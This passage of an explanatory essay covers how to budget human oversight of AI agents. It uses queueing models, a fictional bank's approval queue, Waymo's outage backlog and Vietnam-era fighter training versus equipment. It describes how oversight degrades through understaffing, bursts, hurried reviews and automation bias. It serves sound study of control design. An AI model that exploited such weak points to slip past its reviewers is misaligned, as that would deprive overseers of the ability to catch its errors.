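# Staff or Tools: How to Invest in the Human Oversight of AI Systems

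## What is the choice between overseers and tools?

Human oversight of an AI system means people watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that mitigates the risks of using the system for a particular task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight requires people and usually also equipment and software, so anyone who pays for it has to decide which of these to spend additional money on.

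An imaginary bank has an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The agent handles customer requests by refunding fees, replacing cards and moving money between accounts. Four reviewers check a sample of its actions. The bank can afford either two more reviewers or a better alert system, which would pick out suspicious actions for the reviewers to read.

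### Four things to buy

The reviewers are *overseers*, people whose job is to watch, check, approve or correct what a system does. *Tooling* means the equipment and software used in oversight, and it comes in two kinds. An *assistive tool* helps an overseer see, judge or act faster or more accurately. An *automated check* does part of the checking itself, and may pass some cases without a person seeing them. The bank's alert system is an assistive tool as long as it only puts doubtful refunds at the top of a reviewer's list. It becomes an automated check once the bank lets it release or block a refund by itself, and the bank may not notice the change.

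"Staff" can also mean either more overseers or better-trained ones. The bank thought it had two options, but it has four, and one of those it missed, a course on refund fraud for the four people already there, may well be the cheapest. Military engineers have long made these distinctions. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration*, the US military's account of how it fits people and equipment together, lists manpower, personnel, training and human factors engineering as separate domains, which designers trade off against each other.

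Spending on staff and tools cannot supply everything an overseer needs. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot exercise independent judgment because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. More colleagues give a reviewer time, training gives expertise, and a good assistive tool gives evidence, but authority and incentives have to come from management. A reviewer who is not allowed to stop a payment, or whose bonus depends on cases closed per hour, will not do much better with a new interface. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly lists causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions as requirements for an effective overseer. A user interface can do a lot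 to provide that knowledge but has little effect on the overseer's intentions.

### What each option costs and how it fails

The four options differ in more than price. For a bank of this kind the differences look roughly like this:

| Option | Cost | Lead time | Undoing it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More overseers | Salaries, every year, rising with volume | Months to recruit and induct | Slow and unpleasant | A tired or hurried person misses individual cases |
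| Better-trained overseers | Courses and hours away from the queue, again whenever people leave | Weeks | Nothing to undo, but skill fades | People apply an outdated rule with confidence |
| Assistive tools | Much at the start, little per case, plus upkeep | Months to buy, connect and tune | Easy while people can still work without them | A wrong display misleads everyone who relies on it |
| Automated checks | As for assistive tools, plus testing before release | Often the longest, because of the testing | Easy to switch off, hard if the reviewers have left | The same kind of error gets through every time, unseen |

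The usual argument for tools is cost. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law places people inside automated decisions, observes that copying an oncology algorithm a thousand times is cheaper and faster than training a thousand oncologists. Suppose a reviewer costs the bank $70,000 a year, and the alert system costs $250,000 to install and $50,000 a year to maintain. If the system does as much good as two reviewers, it saves $90,000 a year after maintenance and pays for itself in just under three years. If the volume of requests doubles, the bank would need four extra reviewers to match the system, which would then pay for itself in about thirteen months.

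The $50,000 is the weak number there, because a purchase price is a poor guide to what a tool will cost. FedScoop's *DOD must do better in tracking true costs of software sustainment* reports an estimate by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, that about 70 per cent of a weapon system's life-cycle cost arises after purchase, in operation and support. Estimates of these running costs also tend to rise. GAO's *DOD Identified Critical Cost Growth, and the Army Should Take Action* (2026) reports critical growth in these costs for 14 of the 36 weapon systems that the US defence department reviewed for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Running costs include personnel as well as repairs and maintenance, and GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) found that the crew is the largest single cost over a ship's life, so these figures don't prove that equipment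 costs more to keep than people. The bank should still expect costs after purchase, such as retuning its alerts whenever it changes the agent.

The table makes tooling look more reversible than it is. The step that is hard to reverse is usually the staff cut that the tool was meant to make possible. A bank can switch off an automated check in an afternoon, but it can't get back the reviewers it let go that quickly. Gaube and colleagues also warn that reduced practice and missing feedback erode the expertise of the reviewers who stay.

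Human and tool errors differ in how far they spread. People are inconsistent, which is a weakness, but it also means that two reviewers will often miss different things. An automated check is consistent, so it repeats its mistakes in similar cases. A faulty assistive tool falls somewhere in between, because a person is still reviewing the case but has misleading information. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price retell, instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took the actions that uncovered the core. More operators reading the same panel would have had the same false information.

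Adding overseers can make it unclear who is responsible, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

### Substitutes and complements

Buying one option changes the value of the others. Two inputs are *substitutes* when having more of one lowers the value of adding the other, and *complements* when it raises that value.

Suppose the bank's agent completes 1,000 requests a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Assume for simplicity that a reviewer reads 100 cases a day and recognises every error in them. Four reviewers reading a random 400 cases stop 20 errors a day, and six reviewers stop 30, so the two extra reviewers stop 10 more errors a day.

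Now the bank installs an automated check that goes through all 1,000 cases and blocks 40 of the 50 errors. Of the remaining 10, four reviewers find about 4 and six reviewers find about 6. The two extra reviewers now find 2 more errors a day, down from 10 without the check, so the check and the reviewers are substitutes.

An alert system can have the opposite effect. Suppose it flags 600 actions a day, including 45 of the 50 errors. Four reviewers who read only flagged actions can check 400 and stop 30 errors, while six can check all 600 and stop 45. With the alerts, the two extra reviewers stop 15 more errors, so the alerts and the reviewers are complements.

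| Errors stopped per day | Four reviewers | Six reviewers | Value of the extra two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tooling | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Automated check that blocks 40 errors | 44 | 46 | 2 |
| Alerts that flag 600 cases | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Alerts that flag 300 cases | about 46 | about 47 | about 1 |

The last row describes a more precise version of the same alert system, which finds the same 45 errors but flags only 300 cases. Four reviewers can review those in three quarters of the day and spend the rest on unflagged cases, which contain almost no errors. Two more reviewers would catch about one more error a day. Whether alerts and reviewers are substitutes or complements therefore depends on whether the alerts produce more work than the reviewers can finish, and improving the software can change the answer.

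In the table, the bank stops 30 errors if it adds two reviewers and no new tools. If it keeps its four reviewers and adds the cruder alert system, it also stops 30, and with the sharper system it stops about 46. The bank would want to know how many cases the vendor's product flags on the bank's own data before choosing between staff and software.

The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose reviewers recognise only 60 per cent of the errors they read (their *catch rate*), and a course raises this to 80 per cent. With random sampling, the course raises the number of errors four reviewers stop from 12 to 16. With the cruder alerts, it raises the number from 18 to 24, a gain of six instead of four, because each reviewer sees more errors. These figures leave out automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny, which could lower the catch rate on cases that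 an alert system doesn't flag.

Economists call a related pattern capital-skill complementarity. Zvi Griliches argued in 1969 that equipment complements skilled labour more than it does unskilled labour. In *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality* (1997; journal version Krusell et al., 2000), Ohanian, Violante and colleagues built this difference into a growth model. The model could account for nearly all the variation in the US wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers over thirty years.

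That result describes a whole economy, so it applies to a review team only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the bank's tools would replace the reviewer who compares account numbers and make the reviewer who can recognise an unfamiliar fraud more valuable. Timing may also matter. Bartel and Lichtenberg (1987), in *The Comparative Advantage of Educated Workers in Implementing New Technology*, found that the relative demand for educated workers falls as plant and equipment age. This suggests that losing an experienced reviewer would do the most harm in the month the new system goes live.

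### Three aims that call for different mixes

The example counted only the errors stopped, but the bank would want other things from oversight too. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person involved in an automated decision, among them protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing things down and preserving jobs. Three matter most for a budget, and each requires buying something different: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, and having someone to hold accountable.

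Catching errors depends on volume and on how visible the errors are, and tools often do it well. A bad system can also overwhelm the people doing this work. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize their tax refunds and wages, with no person involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these accusations to be wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were wrong.

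The reviewers may still have performed well. If both groups of accusations started with the same share of false ones, and the reviewers dropped no genuine frauds, then 93 of every 100 accusations were false before review. To bring the false share down to 44 per cent, the reviewers must have thrown out about 87 of those 93, or 94 per cent. The two groups probably did differ, so this figure is only an illustration. But it shows that when a system is nearly always wrong, even reviewers who catch most of its errors can leave a large share of false accusations. Spending money on more reviewers there would have been a mistake.

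**Being able to take over.** If the bank's agent stops working, the alert system doesn't help, because there are no agent actions to flag. The bank's ability to take over depends on how many people can do the work by hand and how recently they have done it. Six reviewers are better than four, but neither group could handle 1,000 requests a day, so the bank also needs a rule for which requests can wait.

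Adding overseers is not enough to achieve this aim. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had fitted them with a flawed automated flight-control system. According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price, the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about the system, and its design did not communicate information effectively between the system and the pilots. A third pilot with the same manual and displays would probably have been no better placed. For this aim, training and assistive tools make each other more useful, because a pilot who has never heard of the system gets little from a warning light about it.

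If the aim is to have someone accountable, the number of reviewers hardly matters. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that a person can fairly answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without those, the overseer is what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that UK and EU law risks making that person a scapegoat. The money is better spent on one senior person with authority to suspend the agent, and on records that show what that person knew at the time.

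Naming a person also does not settle the organisation's own liability. JOLT Digest, the online digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, describes a formula that courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under this formula, a party is at fault if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $90,000 safeguard would have prevented a loss of $4 million that had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss was $200,000 and the bank should have bought the safeguard, even if a reviewer signed off on the transaction.

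These aims can conflict within a single purchase. The automated check in the example more than doubles the number of errors the bank stops. But it also leaves the reviewers with fewer real errors to practise on, which makes them slower to take over. And no reviewer sees the bad payments it releases.

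## How many overseers does a workload need?

In the example so far, the bank's reviewers could read their cases at any time of day. Suppose the bank now requires its agent to get a reviewer's approval before making certain payments. Each of these payments then waits until a reviewer is free, so the bank has to work out how many reviewers it needs to keep that wait short.

### From cases to reviewers

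The calculation starts with the *offered load*, which is the number of cases arriving per hour multiplied by the handling time per case in hours. If 100 approval requests arrive in an hour and a reviewer spends 3 minutes (0.05 hours) on each, the load is 100 × 0.05 = 5, meaning that five hours of review work arrive every hour.

Five reviewers could keep up only if cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly three minutes. In practice, four cases arrive in some minutes and none in others. A reviewer with nothing to do at 10.05 can't save that time for the rush at 10.20, so the team loses capacity in every quiet spell. With exactly five reviewers, the average wait keeps growing indefinitely.

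Call centres have the same problem, and Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe the formula their managers most often use, known as Erlang C. It gives the probability that a new case has to wait:

P = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)!

B = (Rᴺ/N!) × N/(N−R)

- R is the offered load.
- N is the number of reviewers on duty, which must be greater than R.
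- N! is N × (N−1) × … × 1.

The mean wait over all cases, including those that don't wait, is P × T/(N−R), where T is the handling time. For six reviewers, a load of 5 and a handling time of 3 minutes, A is 91.4 and B is 130.2, so P is 0.59 and the mean wait is 0.59 × 3/(6−5), or about 1.8 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Handling time | Load | Share of time busy | Cases that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
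| 6 | 3 min | 5 | 83% | 59% | 1.8 min |
| 7 | 3 min | 5 | 71% | 32% | 0.5 min |
| 8 | 3 min | 5 | 63% | 17% | 0.2 min |
| 4 | 2 min | 3.3 | 83% | 66% | 2.0 min |
| 5 | 2 min | 3.3 | 67% | 33% | 0.4 min |

Adding a seventh reviewer cuts the wait by almost three quarters, and adding an eighth saves only about 19 seconds more. The last two rows show the effect of buying an assistive tool that cuts handling time to 2 minutes. Five reviewers with the tool do slightly better than seven without it, so at this workload the tool can replace two reviewers on duty.

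With six reviewers, the mean wait is 1.8 minutes, but about 2 in every 100 cases wait more than ten minutes. With seven, about 4 in every 10,000 do. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into AI agents, applies Erlang C to *escalations*, the cases that an agent passes to a person, and compares the wait with the time available before the action becomes irreversible. If no operator can respond in that time, SARC requires the system to refuse the action. If the bank refused every payment that had waited ten minutes, it would refuse about two an hour with six reviewers and about one a day with seven.

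The bank can also reduce the number of cases it sends to reviewers. SARC treats the escalation rule and the staffing level as a single decision. If the bank relaxes its rule so that 80 payments an hour need approval instead of 100, the mean wait with six reviewers falls to 0.4 minutes, about the same as if it had kept the rule and hired a seventh. But 20 more payments an hour then go through without anyone seeing them.

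Such a change usually reduces the work by less than it reduces the number of cases, because the cases that are safe to approve without review tend to be the quick ones. Gans and colleagues describe this effect in call centres, where automated phone menus take some calls away from staff and change the average length of those that remain. Suppose half of the bank's 100 approvals take 1 minute and the other half take 5. Removing the quick ones halves the number of cases but cuts the load only from 5 to about 4.2.

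Arrivals can also grow after the bank has settled its staffing. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams in which escalations rise with the amount of work the agents complete, and rise further as the code accumulates technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). Escalations that the developers can't resolve in one work period carry over to the next. Adding agents without adding reviewers therefore increases the load on the same queue.

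Larger teams need proportionately less spare capacity. A common rule of thumb is to have as many staff as the load plus a multiple of its square root. *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for using this rule in moderate-sized teams too. With a multiple of one, a load of 5 needs about 7 reviewers and a load of 50 needs about 57. Those 57 would be busy 88 per cent of the time, yet cases would wait only about six seconds on average.

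### From seats to employees

Seven reviewers on duty fill seven *seats*, positions that someone must occupy while the system runs. If the agent works around the clock, each seat must be staffed for 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours. Leave and public holidays might take 240 of those, sickness 60, and training and meetings 180, which leaves 1,600 hours for reviewing. Dividing 8,760 by 1,600 gives an *availability factor* of about 5.5, the number of employees needed to staff each seat.

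Seven seats therefore require 39 employees, and the five seats that the bank needs with the faster tool require 28. At the $70,000 a year assumed earlier for a reviewer, the tool would save $770,000 a year in staff costs. If it cost as much as the earlier alert system ($250,000 to install and $50,000 a year to maintain), it would pay for itself in a little over four months.

That assumes 100 approvals an hour all night. If only 10 an hour arrive during an eight-hour night, the load falls to 0.5, but the bank would still want two people on duty so that one can take a break. It would then need 30 employees without the tool and 22 with it. The tool saves nothing at night, because the bank would want two people on duty with or without it.

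The factor depends on how much of the day a person can spend at the queue. Gans and colleagues give the example of a call centre that needs 100 agents on the phones, where they are busy 95 per cent of the time. It employs 200 because each agent spends only half the day on the phones. They also report that staff turnover in many call centres exceeded 50 per cent a year, and that hiring and training a replacement often took two or three months. At 50 per cent turnover, the bank would have to replace about 20 of its 39 reviewers every year, and a plan that counted trainees as fully productive would leave it short of reviewers.

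### How many machines one person can supervise

Some overseers look after machines that mostly run by themselves, such as drones or delivery robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* introduced *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

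Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, its fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep going.

This figure has the same flaw as staffing a load of 5 with five reviewers. Each robot takes up one minute in every ten, so ten robots fill the operator's time completely and leave no slack for the moment when two of them stop together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

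Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell call the second cause a loss of *situation awareness*. If the delivery robot spends an average of 30 seconds in the queue and another minute unnoticed, its fan-out falls from 10 to 9/2.5 + 1 = 4.6, so the operator can manage only four robots.

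Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets. Each person supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. The average wait was 35 seconds for queueing and 264 seconds for lost awareness. Predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent when the waits were included, depending on which of four support tools the operator had.

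The smallest cut came with the most automated tool, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. One of the less automated tools, which highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work, did surprisingly badly because its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each tool, so the ranking of the tools is weak evidence. The more useful result is that unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting in both the easier and the harder sessions, so a staffing formula that counts only time in the queue will leave most of the waiting out.

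Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the bank's seven reviewers are already at the limit and eight would be safer. The team of 57 would need to grow to 72, which would cancel most of the staff savings that come from its size. The 70 per cent figure comes from people controlling vehicles, and approving payments may be more or less tiring, so the bank should treat it as a warning and measure its own reviewers' performance.

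Olsen and Goodrich also recognised that interaction time rises as an operator takes on more robots, because the operator has to decide which robot to help and then work out what is happening around it. They thought that working out a robot's situation after every switch probably limited fan-out the most, however capable the robots were. They noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, so a team can raise its calculated fan-out while getting less done.

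### When many cases arrive at once

Erlang C works for cases that arrive independently at a steady average rate, as phone calls often nearly do. Gans and colleagues show hourly records from a small call centre, covering most of 1999, in which waits rose with staff utilisation much as the formula predicts. Requests from AI systems can be far less independent, because many copies of the same software may run into the same problem at the same time.

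Suppose a payment network fails for a few minutes and, when it recovers, 60 extra approvals reach the bank's reviewers at once. With seven reviewers, two are typically free and take a case each, which leaves 58 in the queue. The team finishes seven cases every three minutes, so the last of the 58 waits about 25 minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving and take up five reviewers' worth of time. That leaves two reviewers' worth for the backlog, which takes about an hour and a half to clear.

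| Team | Ordinary mean wait | Wait for the last case in the burst | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reviewers, 3 min per case | 1.8 min | 30 min | 3 hours |
| 7 reviewers, 3 min per case | 0.5 min | 25 min | 1½ hours |
| 8 reviewers, 3 min per case | 0.2 min | 21 min | 1 hour |
| 5 reviewers with the tool, 2 min per case | 0.4 min | 23 min | 1 hour 10 min |

These teams differ greatly on an ordinary day, but all of them leave someone waiting more than 20 minutes after the burst. Without the tool, the bank would need about 25 reviewers to start every case within five minutes, and on average 20 of them would be idle in an ordinary hour.

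Slowing the agents down would be cheaper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should delay requests or pause low-priority agents, unless the organisation can bring in more reviewers. The bank would have to decide in advance which payments can wait.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many operators a centre needs to give driverless cars *remote assistance*, meaning guidance from people at a distance. In their model, a car that expects difficulty asks the centre for help and reports its current state. Software uses that report to simulate a batch of situations the car might soon face, and many operators answer them at the same time. They found that batches strongly affected performance, and they set the number of operators as a multiple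 of the batch size. One of their criteria is that the probability of an arriving batch exceeding the number of free operators should be kept to a small, chosen value. They regard batches as very rapid bursts, so the approach also suits sudden clusters of single requests.

Staffing by batch size removes much of the advantage of a large team. Suppose one operator supervises ten delivery robots and a network fault stops all of them. If each robot takes one minute to fix, the last one waits nine minutes for help. With twenty robots and two operators, the wait is the same. Under the square-root rule, a larger fleet needs fewer operators per robot only if its robots fail independently.

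In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area.

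Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular vehicles first. Handling time can therefore rise when arrivals do, making the backlog worse than a burst calculation with a fixed handling time would predict.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who had co-written the correction to fan-out, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. Its main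 remedy was to give the vehicles more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, and probably helps more with a burst this large than hiring would, but it also means the vehicles cross more dark junctions without human confirmation.

### Hurried reviews and very long cases

Handling time goes into all these formulas as a fixed number, but reviewers change it in response to the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who glances at each AI output, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

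Threshold = θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the penalty for using reviewer time while other cases wait, κ is how quickly checking removes the risk of error, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of their worked cases, risky outputs become more common and the threshold rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent, so the reviewer passes, without checking, any output with less than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. In this model, the reviewer does so to protect the rest of the queue, which is sensible, and not out of laziness or bias. Bartolucci and Vivo do not test this theoretical result on real reviewers.

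The bank could easily mistake hurried reviews for efficient ones. If its seven reviewers respond to the burst by spending 2 minutes on each case instead of 3, they clear the backlog in about half an hour, and the recorded handling time is the same as it would have been with the faster tool. A manager who puts those 2 minutes into the formula will conclude that five reviewers are enough, and a team of five would have to keep hurrying.

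*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when an AI system should hand cases to people, assumes that their work is perfect and constant, which it lists as a limitation. If reviewers' accuracy falls as their backlog grows, escalating more cases can make each review worse. To check whether reviewers have become less thorough as they work faster, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends *seeded tests*, in which the organisation mixes known errors into real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch.

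Very long cases cause a different problem, because an average hides them. For a single reviewer, or a team that works as one, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory:

Mean wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × mean handling time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much handling times vary around their mean. The value of c² is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 under the assumptions of Erlang C.

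Staff or Tools gives an example in which a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI help, review takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of outputs contain an error that the review misses and that later needs a long repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c², which measures variation, rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with the AI, even though the AI shortens the average task. The AI shortens the wait only when a reviewer working by hand would be busy more than about 76 per cent of the time.

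The bank's queue is just as sensitive. Suppose 1 approval in 100 needs a two-hour investigation, while the others are quick enough to keep the average at 3 minutes. The load is still 5, and Erlang C still gives a mean wait of half a minute with seven reviewers, but a common approximation that allows for the variation in review times puts the wait at about four minutes. Investigations occupy two reviewers on average, and when four overlap, the remaining three reviewers can barely keep up with routine payments.

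Separating the two kinds of work would help. If four of the seven reviewers handled routine payments and three handled investigations, a routine payment would wait about a minute, and a payment that needed investigating would wait about half an hour for someone to start on it.

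## What happened when armed forces invested in crews or in equipment?

The bank's calculations treated the benefit of a course or an alert system as known, but buyers seldom know it in advance. Armed forces have been able to study this benefit afterwards, because wars and collisions leave detailed records of how crews and equipment performed. Like people who oversee AI, fighter pilots and sailors steering a ship depend on instruments to notice trouble and have little time to respond.

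### Two services with the same fighter

From 1965, the US Navy and Air Force both fought over North Vietnam in the F-4 Phantom, a fast two-seat jet that began as a missile-armed interceptor. Their opponents flew smaller, more agile Soviet-built MiGs. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that US forces shot down 118 MiGs and lost 55 aircraft between 1965 and 1968, a *kill ratio* of 2.1 to 1. In the last phase of the Korean War, the Air Force's ratio had been 13.9 to 1. The United States stopped bombing the North in late 1968, which gave both services more than three years to improve before the air war resumed.

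The Navy founded its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun. Experienced combat pilots trained F-4 crews against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and the graduates went back to teach their own squadrons. More than 200 naval aviators had attended by mid-1972.

The Air Force decided its problems were mainly technical. It bought a version of the F-4 with a built-in gun, tried several new missiles, and worked on giving its pilots better warning of approaching MiGs. Its training had long favoured ground attack. Between 1954 and 1962, a standard six months of training included more than 100 air-to-ground missions and six air-to-air ones. Officers considered reforms during the war but judged them unfeasible because the service needed pilots in combat as quickly as possible.

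| MiGs shot down and aircraft lost | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Last months before the bombing halt | 9 for 6 (1.5 to 1) | 27 for 24 (1.1 to 1) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 for 2 (12 to 1) | 48 for 24 (2 to 1) |

These are Angevine's counts. The first row covers October 1967 to October 1968 for the Navy and October 1967 to March 1968 for the Air Force. The Navy's later figure covers only its F-4 squadrons.

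The popular reading is that training worked and equipment didn't. Morgan (2025), in *The Same Fight Two Ways*, reports that the Air Force shot down two MiGs for every aircraft it lost throughout the war, while the Navy's ratio rose from 2 to 1 to 12 to 1. *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008) reports that Barry Watts, a defence analyst and retired Air Force officer, considered the Navy's two periods about as close to a controlled experiment as combat allows. The article puts the Navy's improvement at twenty-four-fold, which implies that the Navy had been losing two F-4s for every MiG it shot down.

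The Air Force's ratio nearly doubled from its last months before the halt, and its record looks flat only against a longer baseline. The Navy still improved far more, but the table's second row contains only 26 decisive Navy fights, and two more losses would have halved its ratio. If both services had improved by the same proportion, a gap at least this wide would still arise by luck about one time in eight, according to an approximate statistical test on the eight counts. The Navy's own improvement is less likely to be luck, which would produce one at least as large about one time in 30. Both estimates assume that each fight was independent of the others, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because crews won many of their victories in a few large battles.

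The counts are also uncertain. From Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* gives the Navy's 1972 kill ratio as 6 to 1. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* examines a fight on 29 July 1972 in which Air Force F-4s are recorded as shooting down two MiGs. Some pilots suspected that only one MiG was shot down and that the second "kill" was an American F-4.

### What the Ault Report recommended

The Navy spent money on more than training. In 1968 its most senior officer asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why naval pilots were shooting down so few MiGs and how to make the pilots three times as effective. According to War on the Rocks, US aircraft had fired nearly 600 air-to-air missiles in nearly 360 engagements, with about one kill for every ten missiles.

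Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) sets out Ault's findings, which were mostly about equipment. They came under 14 headings, including production, maintenance, spare parts and inspection. Aircrew training had one heading, and the proposal for a fighter weapons school was the eleventh of its 15 recommendations. Ault's team estimated that the whole programme would cost about $62.5 million at the start and $20 million a year after that.

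The team broke down the performance of the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, into stages that all had to succeed:

Chance of a kill = guidance × motor × crew × fuze

In combat: 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 = 0.13

Here "guidance" covers the aircraft's missile control system as well as the missile. The same multiplication gave 0.57 in tests of newly produced missiles and 0.23 in practice firings by the fleet in the United States. The crew's share of the success rate was 0.99 in the production tests and 0.96 in fleet practice, but only 0.68 in combat.

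Because the stages multiply, crews and equipment are complements here. Ault's team didn't publish the following comparison, but it follows from their figures:

| Kills per 100 Sparrows fired | Crews as in combat | Crews as in fleet practice | Gain from better crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment as in combat | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| Equipment as in fleet practice | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Equipment as in production tests | 39 | 55 | 16 |

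Bringing crews up to their practice standard would have added about 5 kills per 100 shots with the equipment as it performed in combat, and 16 if the equipment had worked as well as it did in the production tests. These estimates assume that the stages were independent, which wasn't quite true.

The crew figure partly reflected the cockpit's equipment. The F-4's missile computer assumed a large bomber flying straight at high altitude, so in a low-altitude fight against a turning MiG the crew had to judge by eye whether the target was within the missile's limits. The displays were also low in the cockpit, so the crew had to look away from the enemy to read them. On a practice range that recorded their shots, experienced fighter pilots took about half of them outside the missile's limits. More practice or a better display could reduce such errors, and Ault's team recommended both.

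The team also found an automated check that did much less than its designers had intended. The newer F-4J's missile control system had built-in tests meant to detect and locate faults. A study at the Navy's Pacific fighter base found that these tests prompted only 20 per cent of maintenance actions, and that they traced the fault to a replaceable unit only 18 per cent of the time. Squadrons spent about half their active maintenance time on the system confirming and locating faults, and the Navy was short of sailors qualified to do that work.

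By 1972 the Navy had a better missile as well as better-trained crews. Angevine reports that the Navy's latest Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, scored 23 kills from 50 firings, while the Air Force's newest Sidewinder scored 4 from 31 attempts. The Air Force asked for the Navy's version but found it didn't fit Air Force launchers and electronics.

If the Navy's 50 shots had succeeded only as often as the Air Force's, they would have produced six or seven kills, and the Navy's overall ratio would have been below 4 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. The missile doesn't explain all of the difference, because Top Gun instructors taught crews how to use it and urged them to choose it over the unreliable Sparrow. Navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills with Sidewinders, while Air Force crews used Sparrows for 30 of their 48.

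The Air Force was also putting less experienced people into its improved aircraft. Its policy was that no pilot should have to serve a second tour in South-East Asia until every pilot had served one, whereas Navy crews usually went back for several cruises. In 1965 the average Air Force fighter pilot had more than 500 hours in his type of aircraft. By June 1968 those facing MiGs averaged 240 hours. The Air Force's results therefore can't show what its new equipment would have achieved with crews as experienced as those it began with.

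No one had tested the equipment properly either. Operational tests had predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71 per cent of the time, but in combat before the halt it succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time. Testers had fired carefully maintained missiles at drones that flew high and didn't turn, and had explained away failures as the result of bad maintenance or mistakes in running the test.

### The case for radar

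William Sayers, who spent 28 years as a US military analyst, rejects the popular account in a 2018 article for HistoryNet. He first objects to the comparison with Korea that made the early years in Vietnam look so bad. The Korean figures counted only the F-86, the best American fighter, while the Vietnam figures counted every kind of US aircraft lost to MiGs, including a rescue helicopter and converted cargo planes. For Air Force F-4s whose mission was to hunt MiGs, the closest equivalent to the F-86, he calculates a kill ratio of 5.5 to 1 over the whole war.

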